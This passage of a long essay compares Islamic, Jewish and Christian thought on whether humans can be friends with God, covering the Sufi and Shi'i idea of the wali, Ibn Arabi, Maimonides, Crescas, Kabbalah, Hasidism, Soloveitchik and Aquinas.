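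Burkh argues much as Abraham does over Sodom in Genesis, by holding God to a standard that God himself has set. Unlike Abraham, he never apologises for speaking, and he gets everything he asks for. Burkh is a slave, yet a prophet has to ask him for help because Burkh is on better terms with God. Burkh also seems to give God something, at least laughter. Al-Ghazali included the story even though his theology did not allow that God could be made happier by Burkh.

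Others in the *Revival* talk to God in the same way. When a man loses his donkey, the only thing he owns, a Sufi named Abu Hafs swears not to take another step until God gives it back, and the donkey appears. Al-Ghazali warns that nobody else should try this. He quotes Junayd, a much more cautious Sufi, who said that God's intimates sometimes say things that ordinary people would take for unbelief.

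God permits only some people to speak to him this freely, and not even every prophet is among them. Moses could tell God that God led people astray as he pleased, and could object to being sent to Pharaoh, though this would have been insolence from anyone else. But when Jonah lost patience, God confined him inside a fish. Jesus was so at ease with God that he pronounced a blessing of peace on himself (Qur'an 19:33), while John the Baptist, who was more fearful, kept silent until God blessed him. Al-Ghazali explains these differences by each person's spiritual state and by what God decreed for him before he was born. God removed Ezra from the list of prophets for asking about that decree.

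## The friends of God in Sufi and Shi'i thought

Burkh, the slave who complained to God until it rained, held no religious office, yet Moses had to ask for his help. Muslims call such a person a *wali* (plural *awliya*), usually translated "friend of God". Only Abraham, Muhammad and a few others had the title *khalil*, but there could be many *awliya*. In Quran 10:62, which Sufi writers often quoted, God promises that his *awliya* will neither fear nor grieve. The next verse describes them simply as people who believe and are mindful of God.

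### One word for both sides

The word *wali* comes from a verb meaning "to be near". *Walāyah*, an encyclopaedia article on the concept, lists next of kin, ally, friend, helper, guardian, patron and saint among the meanings of *wali*. In the Quran, the childless Zechariah asks God for a *wali* to be his heir (19:5), and the *wali* of a murdered man has the right to avenge him (17:33). In Islamic law, a bride's *wali* is the relative who gives her in marriage. In each case the *wali* is close to someone and has rights or duties because of it.

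The Quran uses *wali*, and the related word *mawla*, for either partner in such a bond. God is the *wali* of the believers, whom he leads from darkness into light (2:257), and they are his *awliya* (the plural of *wali*). Likewise, a former master and the slave he had freed were each other's *mawla*. The French word *hôte* similarly means either host or guest, although the two have different roles.

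*Wali* therefore suits a bond between God and a human being better than "friend" does, because it never implied equality. It also explicitly includes patronage, which Eng had to infer from the word "friend" in John. But the fact that God and a human being can both be called *wali* does not mean that they can do the same for each other. God protects his *wali*, but Quran 17:111 denies that God is weak and needs a *wali* to help him.

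Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Awlīāʾ* quotes a definition of *wali* by al-Qushayri, an eleventh-century Sufi, that gives the word a passive and an active sense: God takes complete charge of the *wali*'s affairs, and the *wali* takes it on himself to worship God without interruption. Al-Qushayri insists that both senses must apply to a true *wali*. God and the *wali* therefore both contribute to the friendship, though they give different things, as Aristotle's unequal friends did.

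The noun for this friendship is *walaya* or *wilaya*, which look the same when written without short vowels. Many scholars use *walaya* for closeness and *wilaya* for authority. Nizam al-Din Awliya, a Sufi master in India who died in 1325, used them the other way around: *wilaya* was the love between a master and God, which the master took with him when he died, and *walaya* was what passed between the master and his disciples, which he could leave to a successor. *Morocco and the Problem of Sainthood in Islamic Studies* argues that each idea depends on the other, because a person can only exercise delegated authority if he is close to whoever delegates it. A king's friend, for example, has influence at court because of the friendship. Many of the later disputes about the *awliya* were over this kind of influence.

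### "I become his hearing"

One of the hadiths al-Ghazali quoted, number 6502 in al-Bukhari's collection, describes how God treats his *wali*. In it, Muhammad reports God's own words, which begin with a declaration of war on anyone hostile to the *wali*. Hadith Unlocked translates *wali* as "a friend of Mine", iHadis as "a pious worshipper of Mine" and IslamContent as "a close ally of Mine". "Ally" fits the declaration of war best, since allies fight each other's enemies.

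Masterton's *A Comparative Exploration of the Spiritual Authority of the Awliyā’* quotes a Shi'i version from Ja'far al-Sadiq, who explains that God does not get angry as people do, but has created friends who get angry for his sake. Ja'far adds that whoever humiliates these friends has challenged God to fight.

In al-Bukhari's version, God goes on to say that a servant comes near him by performing the duties God has given him, and that nothing the servant does is dearer to God. The servant then keeps drawing nearer through voluntary acts, such as extra prayers, until God loves him. God then becomes the hearing with which the servant hears, the sight with which he sees, the hand with which he grips and the leg with which he walks. God will give him what he asks for and protect him when he seeks refuge. In the version on iHadis, God adds that he hesitates over nothing as much as over taking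 a believer's soul, because the believer hates death and God hates to disappoint him.

The voluntary acts make this more like friendship than obedience alone would. A tenant who pays his rent on time is only keeping to the lease, but if he also brings his landlady soup when she is ill, they may be becoming friends. God mentions his love only after the voluntary acts, though the servant must still perform the obligatory ones.

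Taken literally, the hadith would mean that God becomes part of a human body or enters one. Al-Ghazali warned against imagining God with a body and against claiming to be one with him. The hadith itself also counts against a literal reading, because the servant still asks God for things and seeks his protection, which he would not need to do if he had become God.

On a moral reading, God guides the person's senses and limbs, so that he listens to what is good, looks at what is permitted and goes where he ought to go. Almuslimplus, which explains hadiths for ordinary believers, also interprets the word *wali* morally. It defines a *wali* as any pious believer, whose share in God's friendship depends on his faith and piety. This reading is theologically safe and anyone can act on it, but "I become his hearing" would be a strange way to describe moral guidance.

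Mystics took the words to mean that the person's own self gives way and God acts through him, so that it is God who hears. On the moral reading, the person still hears for himself and only becomes more careful about what he listens to. The mystical reading follows God's words more closely, but makes it harder to say what is left of the person.

God's hesitation before taking the believer's life, which he still takes, is difficult to explain on any of these readings. It sounds more like a friend's behavior than anything in the kalam account of God's love. Ash'arites would have to take it figuratively, as they did God's love.

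### Al-Tirmidhi on effort and grace

Al-Hakim al-Tirmidhi, who died between 905 and 912, came from Tirmidh, a town on what is now Uzbekistan's border with Afghanistan. Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Ḥakim Termeḏi* credits him with the first theory of a hierarchy among God's friends, which he set out in a book whose title means "The Life of the Friends of God".

Radtke, in *A Forerunner of Ibn al-‘Arabî*, explains that al-Tirmidhi starts by describing how a human being is made up. The intellect is in the head, and the lower self is in the belly, where it comes from a particle of hell that the devil put there. The heart contains a light by which a person can know God, and God decided before creation how much of it each person would have. When the light passes from the heart into the breast, the intellect can recognise it, but the lower self sends up smoke and fire to smother it.

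Anyone who wants to see the light clearly therefore has to overcome his self. He begins by carrying out his religious duties in every detail. Then he watches his self closely and tries to turn its bad qualities into good ones. He may make a lot of progress, but the effort also strengthens the self he is trying to overcome, just as people can become proud of their humility. He can get as far as God's throne, but he finds no way in.

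Al-Tirmidhi distinguishes two kinds of friend of God. The lower is the *wali haqq Allah*, where *haqq* means what a person owes to God. He reaches a point where only God's grace can help him, and by that grace he passes through the spheres of light that are God's names and loses himself in God's essence, which has no name. The higher is the *wali Allah*, whom God draws to himself all at once and whose self, by grace, has been clean since birth.

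A man who has struggled all his life thus ranks below one who never had to. This would seem unfair if friendship with God were a reward, but al-Tirmidhi, whom Masterton quotes, calls *walaya* "a divine gift and not a right the believer earns". Human friendship is not an earned right either. However, al-Tirmidhi also calls *walaya* a covenant, and it is hard to see what the higher kind of friend agreed to, or when, if God had prepared him from birth.

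### Permeation

Ibn Arabi (d. 1240) wrote two commentaries on part of al-Tirmidhi's book and took the mystical reading of the hadith much further. In a chapter on Abraham in *The Seals of Wisdom* (also translated as *The Bezels of Wisdom*), he derives *khalil* from *takhallul*, "permeation", instead of from the words for friendship or need. As evidence he quotes a love poem in which the speaker tells his beloved, "You pervaded the course of my spirit".

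Ibn Arabi holds that Abraham permeated all the qualities of God's essence, as a colour permeates a coloured thing, and that God also permeated the form of Abraham. Ali (2022), in *The Religion of Abraham*, sees in this a reciprocity between God and man. Ibn Arabi compares permeation to water soaking into wool and making it swell. Whatever permeates is hidden in what it permeates, which is visible. When the creature is visible, God is hidden in him and is his hearing, sight, hand and foot, as in the hadith. When God is visible, the creature is hidden in God and is God's hearing and sight. Ibn Arabi added this second case, since in the hadith the servant never becomes God's hearing.

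Ibn Arabi also takes reciprocity unusually far, calling creatures God's "nourishment" and God theirs. He connects this with Abraham's hospitality, because food spreads through every part of the person who eats it. In his account, God gives creatures existence, and they give him the particular forms in which he appears. "He serves me and I serve Him," Ibn Arabi writes, and he asks where God's independence is "when I help Him and assist Him".

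Ibn Arabi distinguishes God's essence from his being a god, so this is less of a denial of aseity than it sounds. He argues that the essence would not be a divinity if it had no relation to creatures. A woman exists before she has children but becomes a mother only by having one. Likewise, God does not depend on creatures for his existence, but without them he would not be anyone's God. Creatures also give him recognition, and Ibn Arabi alludes to a hadith in which God created the world so that he might be known. This may not amount to a need, but it is closer to one than most theologians would have liked.

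Permeation removes the distance that Aristotle thought made friendship with a god impossible, but it may also remove one of the friends. Ali reports that Sufis described *khulla* as *fana*, "annihilation", in which, according to the fourteenth-century writer Haydar Amuli, a person sees nothing other than God. Ali explains Abraham's dream of sacrificing his son in the same way, saying that God meant him to slay "otherness". But friendship requires two distinct parties, and if Abraham hears God's words with God's own hearing, God seems to be talking to himself. Christian mystics who wrote about union with God ran the same risk.

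Whether annihilation in God is compatible with friendship depends on what it destroys. A violinist in a quartet may be so absorbed that she forgets herself, but she is still there playing her part. If annihilation is like this, the person loses only his preoccupation with himself and is a better friend without it. Al-Tirmidhi's highest friends seem to be of this kind, since they lose themselves in God and can then lead other people. But if only God ever truly existed, there was never anyone else for him to befriend.

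It is unclear which of these Ibn Arabi meant. In the poem that ends the chapter he writes that "we are His" and also that "we are ours", which allows for two distinct beings. But he also says that existence belongs to God and only overflows onto creatures, who contribute what they are but not the fact that they exist. Abraham would then be distinct from God, but perhaps only as a colour is distinct from the coat it colours, which is not enough for friendship. Union can solve the disparity problem only if it is incomplete, because friendship requires two.

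### Friends and prophets

If God is the hearing of his friends, they might seem not to need prophets. In the ninth century some Muslims apparently ranked the friends of God above the prophets, and the Sufi al-Kharraz (died 899) wrote a short treatise against this view. Al-Tirmidhi also placed the prophets higher. Muhammad had brought the law, and a man who thought he outranked Muhammad might decide that the law no longer applied to him.

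Later writers used paired terms to distinguish prophets from God's friends. Prophets receive revelation, work miracles and are sinless, while God's friends receive inspiration, work wonders and have God's protection from sin. Al-Hujwiri, an eleventh-century Sufi whom Masterton cites, held that this protection covers only evil that would amount to denying their friendship with God.

Ibn Arabi agreed that a prophet is superior to a friend of God who is not a prophet. But every prophet is also a friend of God, and Ibn Arabi held that a prophet's friendship with God is higher than his prophecy. Similarly, an ambassador who is the king's closest friend may value the friendship more than the post, and the friendship will continue after he retires. This does not place the king's other friends above him. Ahmad Sirhindi, a seventeenth-century Indian Sufi who rejected much of Ibn Arabi's teaching,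 accepted this view, as Encyclopaedia Iranica notes.

Muslims also disagreed about whether anyone could recognise God's friends. In one hadith, God says that they are beneath his domes and that he alone knows them. A Sufi named Salimi thought people could recognise them by their gentle speech, generosity and willingness to accept any excuse. Friends whom nobody could identify would have no public authority, but al-Tirmidhi gave God's friends a great deal. According to Radtke, al-Tirmidhi held that Muhammad's true successors were forty friends of God, who ensure that God's law is properly applied and so keep the world in existence. When one dies, God appoints another. Al-Tirmidhi explicitly denied this role to the caliphs and to Muhammad's family.

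### The walaya of Ali

Shi'is believe that Muhammad gave the succession to his family. Shortly before his death, on the way back from his last pilgrimage, he told a gathering of Muslims, "He whose *mawla* I am, Ali is his *mawla*." Sunnis usually take *mawla* here to mean a friend whom Muslims should love and support, while Shi'is take it to mean a master whom they must obey.

The rest of the saying could support either reading. Muhammad begins by asking whether he is not closer to the believers than they are to themselves, which sounds like a claim to authority, but he ends by asking God to befriend whoever befriends Ali, which sounds like an appeal for affection. *Walāyah* finds the earliest certain evidence for the Shi'i interpretation in the poems of al-Kumayt, who was born in 680, almost fifty years after Muhammad died. Others may well have read it that way before him.

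In Shi'i teaching, *walaya* is also what believers owe to Ali and the imams descended from him. It includes love, loyalty and recognition of the imams as the true interpreters of the Quran. Muhammad al-Baqir, an imam of the early eighth century, called *walaya* the most important duty in Islam, and Shi'is came to hold that no act of obedience to God is valid without it. His son Ja'far al-Sadiq described Muhammad's successors as the gates through which people reach God.

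This is a practical answer to the disparity problem, because someone who finds it hard to love an infinite God can love a human being who is close to God. It addresses free agreement less well, because God appoints each imam, no imam may choose his own successor, and believers must be loyal to the imam to be saved. Twelver Shi'is, the largest Shi'i group, also hold that the twelfth imam has been in hiding since 873 or 874, so believers now cannot see the human friend either.

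Some Shi'is argue that only the imams are *awliya*. Masterton cites a saying of the imam Musa al-Kazim that helping "one of our friends" is like helping all the imams, which suggests a wider use of the word. But these people are friends of the imams, and not necessarily friends of God in the same sense.

Masterton also suspects that Sufis took many of their ideas about *walaya* from the imams without giving them credit, and notes that al-Tirmidhi travelled through Iraq, where he could have encountered the imams' teachings. Encyclopaedia Iranica's article on the *awliya* calls this unlikely in al-Tirmidhi's case because he wrote a harsh polemic against the Shi'is. The polemic is weak evidence, since he could hardly have attacked Shi'i doctrine without knowing something about it. The encyclopaedia's article on al-Tirmidhi says that he adopted certain Shi'i ideas without necessarily becoming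 a Shi'i, which seems more likely.

### Asking God's friends for help

In the hadith, God promises to give his friend whatever he asks for, so it seems sensible to have the friend ask on one's behalf. *Morocco and the Problem of Sainthood in Islamic Studies* compares a *wali* to a king's protégé, whom humbler people ask to speak to the king for them. The *wali* is God's client and a patron to the people who seek his help. Muslims have asked living *awliya* for such help and have also visited the tombs of dead ones.

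The belief that God has *awliya*, or friends, comes from the Quran. Alfred Bel, a French historian writing in 1938, thought that Sufism had introduced them to North Africa, and that the remote God of "Arab" Islam allowed no intermediaries. But Bel was writing for colonial officials, and French policy was to set Berber religion apart from Arab Islam.

Muslim critics of the practice quoted the Quran as well. In 39:3 God condemns people who take *awliya* other than him and say they worship them only to come nearer to him. Ibn Taymiyya believed that God has friends and saw nothing wrong in asking a living person to pray for you, but he objected to calling on the dead. He also rejected the comparison with a royal court. Kings need courtiers because they do not know everything that happens in their kingdoms, cannot govern alone and sometimes must be persuaded to be kind, but none of this is true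 of God. Wahhabis and Salafis have made similar objections in modern times.

Ibn Taymiyya argues that because God is transcendent and nothing like a king, even the humblest person can speak to him directly. Defenders of the practice reply that God's friends only pray and that God alone grants the request. Asking a saint to pray for you, they say, is like asking your grandmother to, and makes neither of them a god. This is a fair answer when people ask a saint for his prayers, but not when someone at a tomb asks the saint himself for a son.

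## Maimonides, Crescas and the Kabbalists on whether love runs both ways

Moses Maimonides (1138–1204), a physician at Saladin's court and the leader of Egypt's Jews, lived in Muslim countries all his life and read Aristotle in Arabic. Like the Ash'arites, he denied that God has emotions, but like al-Ghazali he thought that people can really love God. He wrote the *Mishneh Torah*, a code of Jewish law, and the *Guide of the Perplexed*, a philosophical book for readers troubled by the Bible's human-like God.

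### The lovesick philosopher

Maimonides opens his code's chapter on love, which Sefaria's *Mishneh Torah, Repentance* gives in Hebrew and English, by saying that nobody should keep the commandments to earn blessings or escape curses. He allows teachers to start children, women and most ordinary men with these motives, then gradually reveal to them the secret of serving God from love. Someone who serves from love "does what is true because it is true". Few people, even among the wise, reach this level. Abraham did, and Maimonides thinks this is why God called him *ohev*, "one who loves".

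Maimonides compares proper love of God to that of a man who cannot stop thinking about a woman, whether he is sitting down, getting up, eating or drinking, though love of God should be even stronger. The comparison suits love better than friendship, because the woman need not know that the man exists. Maimonides also calls the whole Song of Songs a parable of this love. Both lovers speak in the Song, but he quotes only the woman here, saying that she is lovesick.

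The chapter ends with a rule that people love God only as much as they know him, so anyone who wants to love God must study as far as his mind allows. Maimonides also holds that people who worship fervently but have false beliefs about God are worshipping something they have imagined. *Hasdai Crescas's Philosophical Biblical Exegesis* (Weiss 2022) quotes his advice in the *Guide* (III.51) to people who have already understood what they can. When they lie awake at night, they should think of nothing but "intellectual worship". Abraham, Isaac, Jacob and Moses went further, according to *Maimonides on Perfecting Perfection* (Weiss 2017), because they could attend to worldly business "with their limbs only" while their minds stayed on God.

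But Maimonides thinks nobody can know what God is. Gellman (2024), in *The Problem of God in Jewish Thought*, explains this view with the example of a fire, which melts, cooks, burns and gives light through one simple nature. God likewise does many things, and people call him merciful when he does what a merciful person would do. They can describe God himself only by saying what he is not. Maimonides holds that God's providence and human providence share only a name (III.23). He denies that there is any relation between God and other things, since they do not share even existence (I.52).

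The rule about love and knowledge can still hold, because people can study God's works even if they cannot study his essence. Similarly, someone who studies a composer's scores for thirty years may love her more each year and better understand why she deserves it. But he has never met her, and his devotion does not make her fond of him.

Near the end of the *Guide* (III.53), Maimonides says God showed loving-kindness by bringing everything into being, though nothing had a claim on him. This kindness extends to a stone as much as to Abraham. Gellman concludes that Maimonides' God "does not have intimate love for you". The wise love God for what he is, as Aristotle's best friends love each other, but God is not a friend to any particular person.

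Some scholars find a more personal God in Maimonides, and the deliberate contradictions in the *Guide* leave room for this reading. Herbert Davidson, whom Weiss cites, insists that Maimonides wanted to keep some measure of personality for God. Eliezer Goldman argued that God's loving-kindness lies in his choice to create. Weiss doubts both readings because Maimonides ascribes attributes only to God's actions. But she accepts that people have some relation to God through the intellect, which Maimonides calls a "bond" in III.51, despite what he says in I.52. Howard Kreisel suggests that Maimonides stressed different sides of his view for different purposes, which is probably the best available explanation of the contradiction.

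The bond makes Maimonides' God less remote than I.52 suggests. At its height it brings an intense joy, which Maimonides sees described in the rabbinic tradition that Moses, Aaron and Miriam died by God's kiss. But the person strengthens the bond by thinking about God and weakens it by thinking about other things. God does not move closer, much as al-Ghazali's God stays still while the worshipper approaches.

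### Crescas on the greater love

Hasdai Crescas (c. 1340–c. 1410), a rabbi from Barcelona, lost his son in 1391, when mobs killed thousands of Spanish Jews and many more became Christians. In a letter about the massacres, he called his son an "unblemished lamb". In his last years he wrote *Light of the Lord* (*Or Hashem*, translated by Roslyn Weiss in 2018) to challenge the *Guide*. He feared that Maimonides was giving educated Jews a philosophical excuse to abandon Judaism.

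Maimonides and Crescas disagreed even about how Abraham came to know God. A rabbinic parable compares Abraham to a traveller who sees a castle lit up, or perhaps on fire, and wonders whether it can really have no master. The master looks out and says that he is its master. The traveller could infer that the castle had a master, but he could get to know him only if the master showed himself. In Maimonides' version, the young Abraham works out for himself that something must be turning the heavens, and God does not announce himself. Crescas thinks that Abraham was only inclined towards the truth, and remained in some doubt until God made himself known.

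Crescas could say that God loves people because he thought "love" means the same thing when applied to God as when applied to people. He held that God's essence is beyond human understanding, but that God's attributes have the same definitions as the corresponding human ones, except that they are infinite. Weiss writes in her introduction that this allows for a "two-way relationship". Crescas's view also makes God more like his creatures than Maimonides could have accepted.

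Harvey (2024), in *Hasdai Crescas & Leone Ebreo on Love and Joy*, quotes Crescas's main argument. Love is pleasure of the will. A perfect being loves what is good, and the more perfect it is, the more it loves and the more pleasure it takes in doing so. God is infinitely perfect, and he shows his love of good by creating and constantly sustaining the universe. His love must therefore be greater than any his creatures have for him.

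Philosophers objected that joy is a passion, something that happens to a person, and that only beings with bodies have passions. Crescas answered that God's joy is an action. When the Psalmist says, "Let the Lord rejoice in His works" (104:31), the rejoicing is God's act of giving them existence and goodness. Crescas also considered the objection that people enjoy receiving a gift more than giving one. He replied that pleasure in giving is essential to God, so no creature's pleasure can compare with God's.

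Crescas was more cautious about attributing sadness to God than joy. Genesis says that God was sad at heart before the flood, and Crescas took this to mean only that people had failed to act as God intended. His God can therefore be disappointed only figuratively. If God's joy simply is his giving, it also does not seem to depend on how anyone receives the gift. Crescas is therefore closer to al-Ghazali than his warmer language suggests.

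Crescas cited the Bible's wording as evidence that God's love for people is stronger than their love for God. Isaiah 41:8 uses the ordinary Hebrew word for love for Abraham's love of God, while Deuteronomy 10:15 uses *hesheq*, passionate love, for God's love of the patriarchs. This evidence is weak because Psalm 91:14 uses the same verb for a person who loves God. Maimonides had cited that verse in the *Guide* to describe human love at its most intense.

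Crescas's argument from God's perfection reverses what most Greek philosophers thought. Aristotle says that the better of two unequal friends should be loved more than he loves. Plato, in the *Symposium*, treats love as desire for what one lacks, so a god who lacked nothing would have no reason to love. Crescas holds that love comes from abundance, and that whoever has the most to give loves the most.

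Harvey points out in a note that Aristotle says something similar in Book IX of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, where he observes that benefactors love the people they have helped more than those people love them, just as poets are excessively fond of their own poems. Crescas in effect makes God the greatest of all benefactors. This does not quite break Aristotle's rule, which is about how much love each friend deserves. Crescas agrees that God deserves the strongest love anyone can conceive, but thinks that God will always love more than he is loved.

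But the rule was meant to help an inferior friend catch up by loving more. If God, who is already superior, also loves more, human beings fall behind in love too.

Judah Abravanel, known as Leone Ebreo, borrowed much of this account about a century later for his *Dialogues of Love*, but left open who loves more. In the book Philo courts Sophia while teaching her philosophy, and their courtship represents God's relationship with the universe. Sophia remarks that a lover's joy lies in union with the beloved, whether the beloved is above or below him. Harvey wonders whether she means that true love is always equal. Leone promised a fourth dialogue that might have answered the question, but either he never wrote it or it is lost.

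### What Crescas's God asks for

Crescas thought that people could love God without being philosophers. Maimonides had recommended silence as the best way to praise God, citing Psalm 65:2, "Silence is praise to thee". Crescas pointed to the next verse, where "all flesh" comes to the God who hears prayer, and took "all flesh" to include imperfect people. Yeshivat Har Etzion (2021) quotes his view that God accepts a prayer according to the worshipper's devotion, so God may accept the prayer of a devout person with little learning more readily than that of a great scholar. For Aristotle, friends share a life by talking to each other, and praying to a God who listens is much more like that than contemplating God in silence.

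It is harder to say what people can give to Crescas's God. Segal (2023), in *Crescas, Hard Determinism, and the Need for a Torah*, reconstructs an answer from several of Crescas's remarks. To love someone is to be willing to act for him. Nobody can benefit God, so people can act for him only by doing what he wants because he wants it. If he wanted only their love, they would have to love him as a means of doing what he wanted. But the strongest conceivable love cannot be a means, because a person who loves one thing for the sake of another loves the second more. God therefore asks for something other than love, such as honouring the Sabbath or not wearing wool and linen together, which gives people something to do for him.

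On this reading, the rule about wool and linen may even express love better because it has no obvious purpose. A man who gives up smoking because his friend asks him to may be doing it partly for his health, but if he walks past a particular tree every morning because she asks him to, he is doing it for her. Many Ash'arites thought that loving God simply was obeying him, whereas here obedience expresses a love that people already have, though God still gains nothing from it.

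Scholars disagree about whether Crescas thought people love God freely. Segal reads him as a determinist who held that God's will causes everything, including people's feelings, and that nobody deserves credit for anything. Weiss objects that Crescas counts choice among the beliefs without which there could be no Torah, and argues that Crescas allows for it in people's efforts and attitudes. Jacob, for example, prayed, sent gifts and prepared for war before he met his brother Esau, although God had promised to protect him. According to Crescas, Jacob knew the promise would come true through some chain of causes, so he could help bring it about. That explains why Jacob's efforts had a point, but not how they were free. Segal seems right that Crescas's arguments for determinism, if they work, apply to efforts and attitudes as well.

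Crescas uses the rabbis' account of the covenant at Sinai to argue that people can willingly embrace what they first accepted under constraint. In that account, the Israelites stood beneath the mountain and accepted the Torah under threat of death. Centuries later, after God had saved the Jews in the time of Esther, they accepted it again, gladly. Many friendships also begin under constraint, as when a teacher makes two children sit together.

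### Giving God something

Some early rabbis went further than Crescas and said that God needs people. Gellman quotes a saying in which God tells Israel, "The two of us need each other," and another in which righteous people increase God's power. The Kabbalists, Jewish mystics whose most important book, the Zohar, appeared in the thirteenth century, built this idea into an elaborate account of the universe.

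The highest reality in Kabbalah is Ein Sof, "the Infinite", whose essence is as unknowable as that of Maimonides' God. Divine light flows from Ein Sof through ten vessels, usually called *sefirot*, and down to the material world. The vessels on the right carry love, those on the left carry judgment, and those in the middle combine the two into mercy. Human sin upsets this order and sends the Shekhinah, God's presence in the world, into exile from the realms above.

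People can repair the damage by keeping the commandments with the right intention. The Zohar says that when Jews repent and blow the ram's horn at New Year, they awaken another horn on high, which arouses mercy and makes judgment depart. Posture also matters. Menahem Azariah da Fano reported the sixteenth-century Kabbalist Isaac Luria's teaching that a person at prayer should hold his hands over his heart, with the right hand, which stands for compassion, clasping the left.

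A Kabbalist can therefore wish God well by hoping that the Shekhinah's exile will end, and he can help end it through his morning prayers. Gellman adds that only human beings can do this work.

The Kabbalists' attempts to influence the divine light can look more like controlling a source of power than like friendship. According to Gellman, the Kabbalists lived in constant fear of divine judgment and of the evil forces allied with it, at a time when Christians were killing and expelling Jews. Most Kabbalists also counted non-Jews among those evil forces and thought that only Jews could influence the divine light.

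### Cleaving to God

The practice of devekut, "cleaving" to God, is more personal. It became central to Hasidism, the movement that Israel Baal Shem Tov inspired in eighteenth-century Ukraine. The first printed Hasidic book describes the 613 commandments of the Torah as advice on how to achieve devekut. The Baal Shem Tov, or one of his followers, told people studying religious texts to stop every hour and bind themselves to God, though he conceded that they still had to study.

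In Hasidic stories, people can talk to God and even tease him. Levi Yitzhak of Berditchev once wished God good morning and presented him with a court summons from the people of Israel. In another story, a boy playing hide-and-seek runs home in tears because nobody came to look for him. His father tells him that now he knows how God feels. The God of these stories wants to be found, so people can give him something they could not give Maimonides' God.

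Few Jewish writers described this closeness as friendship. Goshen-Gottstein, in *Understanding Jewish Friendship, Extending Friendship Beyond Judaism*, finds that Jewish sources say little about friendship and usually value a friend for his help in studying the Torah. The Hasidic master Israel of Kozhnitz was one exception. The Mishnah, an early collection of rabbinic teachings, advises "get yourself a friend", and he took the friend to be God, who dwells in anyone who makes his body fit for the divine presence. His reading depends on a Hebrew verb that can mean either making friends or attaching oneself. Goshen-Gottstein objects that this reading empties friendship of its content and replaces it with union with God.

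The Zohar applies the same advice to a human friend. It says that when a person seeks God with all his heart, God must already live in that heart, so others should pay any price for that person's company. He resembles the Muslim *wali*, whom people also sought out because he was close to God.

Devekut, or cleaving to God, carries the same risk as Ibn Arabi's permeation, that one of the two friends may disappear. Some Hasidic masters taught that a person's innermost self is part of God, in which case cleaving to God means finding one's true self. But Levi Yitzhak clearly thought that he and God were separate, since he summoned God to court.

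### Can God need anything?

Maimonides had insisted on God's aseity, meaning that God depends on nothing outside himself. The Kabbalists' view seems to conflict with this, because if human deeds can help or harm God, he depends on his creatures.

One reply is that Ein Sof needs nothing, and that human deeds affect only the vessels below it. This reply works only if the vessels are distinct from Ein Sof, and Gellman notes that Kabbalists interpreted them in two ways. Some took them to be divine realities. People who repair the vessels would then be doing something for God, but critics accused Kabbalists of believing in a "Tenity", which the critics considered no better than the Christian Trinity. Others took the vessels to be metaphors for the different uses of God's light. This avoids the charge, but it means that people change only how the light reaches them and give God nothing.

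Meir ibn Gabbai, a sixteenth-century Kabbalist, argued against the philosophers that worship meets a need on high. A defender could add that God chose to have this need when he made a world whose harmony depends on human beings. In the same way, a father who is able to cook may put his daughter in charge of the salad. If she forgets, there is no salad, but he depends on her only because he decided to. This seems to me the best of the replies, since God would still depend on nothing else for his existence, yet what people did would matter to him.

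Posen Library's *Mikveh Yisra’el (The Hope of Israel)* gives a different reply, that God's love is the most trustworthy because he needs nobody. But this reply does not give people anything to do for him.

### A community with God in it

Joseph Soloveitchik (1903–1993), a leading American Orthodox rabbi, was more concerned with how God could keep people company than with what God might need. His essay *The Lonely Man of Faith* (1965) interprets the two accounts of Adam's creation in Genesis as describing two sides of every human being. In the first chapter, God creates man and woman together and tells them to fill the earth and subdue it. This Adam wants dignity and control over nature, and he works with other people because they are useful to him. In the second chapter, God forms Adam from dust and places him alone in a garden. This Adam wants to know why he exists and who is with him, and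 success cannot cure his loneliness. He finds a companion only after giving up part of himself, when God makes Eve from his side.

Soloveitchik says they form a covenantal community of three members, because God joins it too. God is still their leader and teacher, but he is also their comrade. Unlike al-Ghazali's lovers of God, who preferred to be alone with him, Soloveitchik's have to share his company with other people.

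Soloveitchik holds that a covenant is valid only if both sides agree to it freely, take on duties and respect each other's rights. At Sinai, God sent Moses to offer the people a covenant and waited for their answer (Exodus 19:3–8), though a rabbinic story in which God threatens them with death suggests that they had little choice. God and the people are equal in their standing under the agreement, but not in power.

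The members also share a conversation. In the age of the prophets, God spoke first and people listened. When prophecy ended, Jews continued the conversation through prayer, in which people speak and God listens. Soloveitchik treats prophecy and prayer as a single dialogue. But a believer today has to trust that God is listening, because God has not spoken through a prophet for more than two thousand years.

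No one can stay in this community all the time, because God also wants people to farm, build and cure diseases, and so keeps sending them back to the first Adam's work. Soloveitchik thinks that they must move between the two all their lives, without ever being fully at home in either.

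## Aquinas on charity as friendship

Thomas Aquinas (c. 1225–1274), an Italian Dominican friar, thought that human beings join God by sharing in the happiness he has always had, whereas Soloveitchik's God joins a human community. Aquinas thought this shared happiness was enough to make God and human beings friends.

He defends this view in the part of the *Summa Theologiae*, his long, unfinished textbook of theology, that deals with charity (*caritas*). By charity he means the virtue of loving God for his own sake and other people for God's sake, which may lead to giving to the poor but is not the same thing. Aquinas thinks that people can have this virtue only as a gift from God. In Question 23 of the *Secunda Secundae*, which Aquinas.cc's *Charity, Considered in Itself* gives in Latin and English, he first asks whether charity is friendship.

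### The argument of question 23

Aquinas starts with three objections to the view that charity is friendship, each based on Aristotle. Aristotle held that nothing is more characteristic of friends than living together, but in the Book of Daniel the Babylonian king's astrologers say that the gods do not live among mortals (2:11). Aristotle also held that friends love each other back, but charity includes love of enemies, who do not love back. Finally, he recognised only three kinds of friendship, based on usefulness, pleasure and virtue. Charity is not the useful or the pleasant kind, and it cannot be the virtuous kind because Christians have to love sinners.

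Aquinas's list of objections does not include Aristotle's main argument, that the gods are too far above human beings to be their friends. The University of Notre Dame's *Treatise on Charity*, a set of notes on the text, interprets the objection about living together as a point about unequal dignity, but Aquinas mentions only where God lives. He discusses inequality in another work.

Aquinas counters the objections to calling charity friendship with John 15:15, where Jesus calls his disciples friends. His own argument starts from Aristotle's rule that friends wish each other good for the other's sake, whereas people who love wine want it for themselves. Aquinas adds that this mutual goodwill has to rest on some *communicatio*, or sharing.

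Adams (1994), in *Loving God and One's Neighbor*, explains that *communicatio* was the usual Latin translation of Aristotle's *koinonia*, an association or common interest. Relatives share a family, citizens a city, and soldiers a war. Even passengers on the same bus have a slight association, with its own small courtesies. Aquinas thinks that what people share affects how they should love each other, so one should love relatives more in family matters and fellow citizens more in politics.

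Aquinas holds that God and human beings have happiness in common, because God "communicates His happiness to us", and that some kind of friendship must rest on this sharing. He cites Paul, who tells the Christians of Corinth that God has called them into the fellowship of his Son (1 Corinthians 1:9). Charity is the love that rests on this sharing, so Aquinas concludes that it is friendship with God.

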